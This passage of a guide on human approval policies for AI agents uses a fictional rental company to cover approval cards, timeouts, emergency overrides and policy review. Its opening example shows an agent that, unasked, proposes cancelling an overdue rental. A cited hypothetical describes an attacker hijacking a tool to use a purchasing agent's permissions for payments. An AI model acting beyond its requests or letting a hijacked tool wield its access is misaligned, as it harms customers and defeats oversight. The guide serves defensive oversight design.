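| Who asked | Nobody. The invoice is 40 days overdue. |
| Effects | Emails the school now and offers the cello to another school in 24 hours |
| How to undo it | Reinstate the rental within 24 hours |
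| Not checked | Whether the school disputes the invoice |
| The agent's explanation | "The customer appears to have abandoned the rental." |

The "not checked" row tells her what to find out before she decides. In this case she would probably phone the school.

Plain-language explanations help only if they are complete. Tencent's agent explains complicated commands to its users, and IMDA reproduces its explanation of a command that backs up a database. The explanation describes the command as a read-only operation that leaves the database unchanged, which is true of the database. But the backup file's name contains only the date, so a second backup on the same day overwrites the first. If the second attempt fails because of a wrong password, the earlier, good backup is lost. A program that listed every file the command writes to would have shown the approver this risk.

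IMDA suggests that the approver write a justification before deciding on the riskiest requests. Larkfield requires this only for two-person actions, and each approver writes theirs before seeing the other's.

### When nobody answers

An approval request may arrive when no reviewer is available, and none of the following guidance treats silence as approval. AWS advises setting a time limit, after which the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back on a safe default. IMDA recommends denying the action if nobody can be reached, and the Australian Signals Directorate says agents should stop and escalate when they are uncertain.

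At Larkfield, a request goes to a second person after 30 minutes and expires after two hours. The agent can work on something else in the meantime. If it still needs the action later, it must submit a new request with current facts, because an approval based on yesterday's row count may no longer be safe. Requests made at night wait until 9:00, when the two hours start.

Stopping isn't always safe, though. Suppose the agent takes the website offline to move a database and then needs approval to switch to the new copy. If nobody answers, the site stays down. The agent should get approval for the whole sequence before it starts, including the steps for returning to the old database if something goes wrong.

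AWS also recommends monitoring how many requests are waiting. A growing queue may mean that the company needs another approver or that a rule requires approval too often.

### Emergency access

SP 800-53 has a control for emergencies, AC-3(10), which lets people in chosen roles override access rules under conditions the organisation has set in advance. NIST's examples are a threat to human life and an event that endangers an organisation's critical work. The system has to record every override.

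Larkfield's website fails at 8:00 on the first day of term, when hundreds of schools are trying to collect instruments. The engineer on call declares an emergency by signing in to a separate system with her own phone. For one hour, the coding agent may restart live servers and return to the previous release without asking. It still can't delete backups, turn off logs or change its own permissions, because the company would need those safeguards most if the agent made a mistake during an outage. The next day, someone who wasn't involved reads the record and checks that the emergency was real.

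The agent can ask the engineer to declare an emergency, but it can't declare one itself or use the emergency sign-in.

Two-person approval causes a problem when only one approver is available. NIST advises organisations to consider this problem where public safety may require an immediate response. A hospital might let one doctor restore access to medication records, with a review within the hour. Larkfield can wait for the second approver, since the worst outcome for its customers is receiving a violin late.

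### Keeping the policy current

A policy can become unsafe even if nobody edits it. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical company that gives a purchasing agent broad access and checks its permissions only at the start. Other agents gradually start to rely on it. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and can use the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments.

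Under AC-1, an organisation reviews its access policy at a set interval and after certain events, such as an audit finding, a security incident or a change in the law. An agent policy needs a few more triggers. Larkfield reviews the affected rules whenever it adds a tool, gives an agent a new credential or switches to a new model, and whenever its supplier changes a default rule. It reviews the whole policy every six months.

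Each rule that allows an action also has an expiry date, after which the action needs approval again until the system's owner renews the rule. Some approvals in Tencent's agent expire in a similar way. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, but permission to run a shell command is permanent for that project or command. The opposite seems safer, since a shell command can do more damage than most edits, although the agent does ask again if a later command looks suspicious.

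Records can show where the policy needs work, but they are easy to misread. IMDA recommends tracking how often people reject or modify the agent's actions and how quickly they respond, because few rejections and fast responses may mean that people approve without reading. If Larkfield's office manager approves all 25 requests in two weeks, though, the requests may all have been harmless.

Larkfield can find out by occasionally planting a request she should refuse, such as cancelling the rental of a school that has paid, with the real action disabled. If she refuses the planted requests and approves the rest, the rule probably requires approval too often and the company can narrow it. If she approves the planted ones too, the prompt isn't protecting anything. The company should then rewrite the prompt, send fewer prompts, or find a safeguard that doesn't depend on her attention, such as a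 longer hold before the instrument goes to another school.
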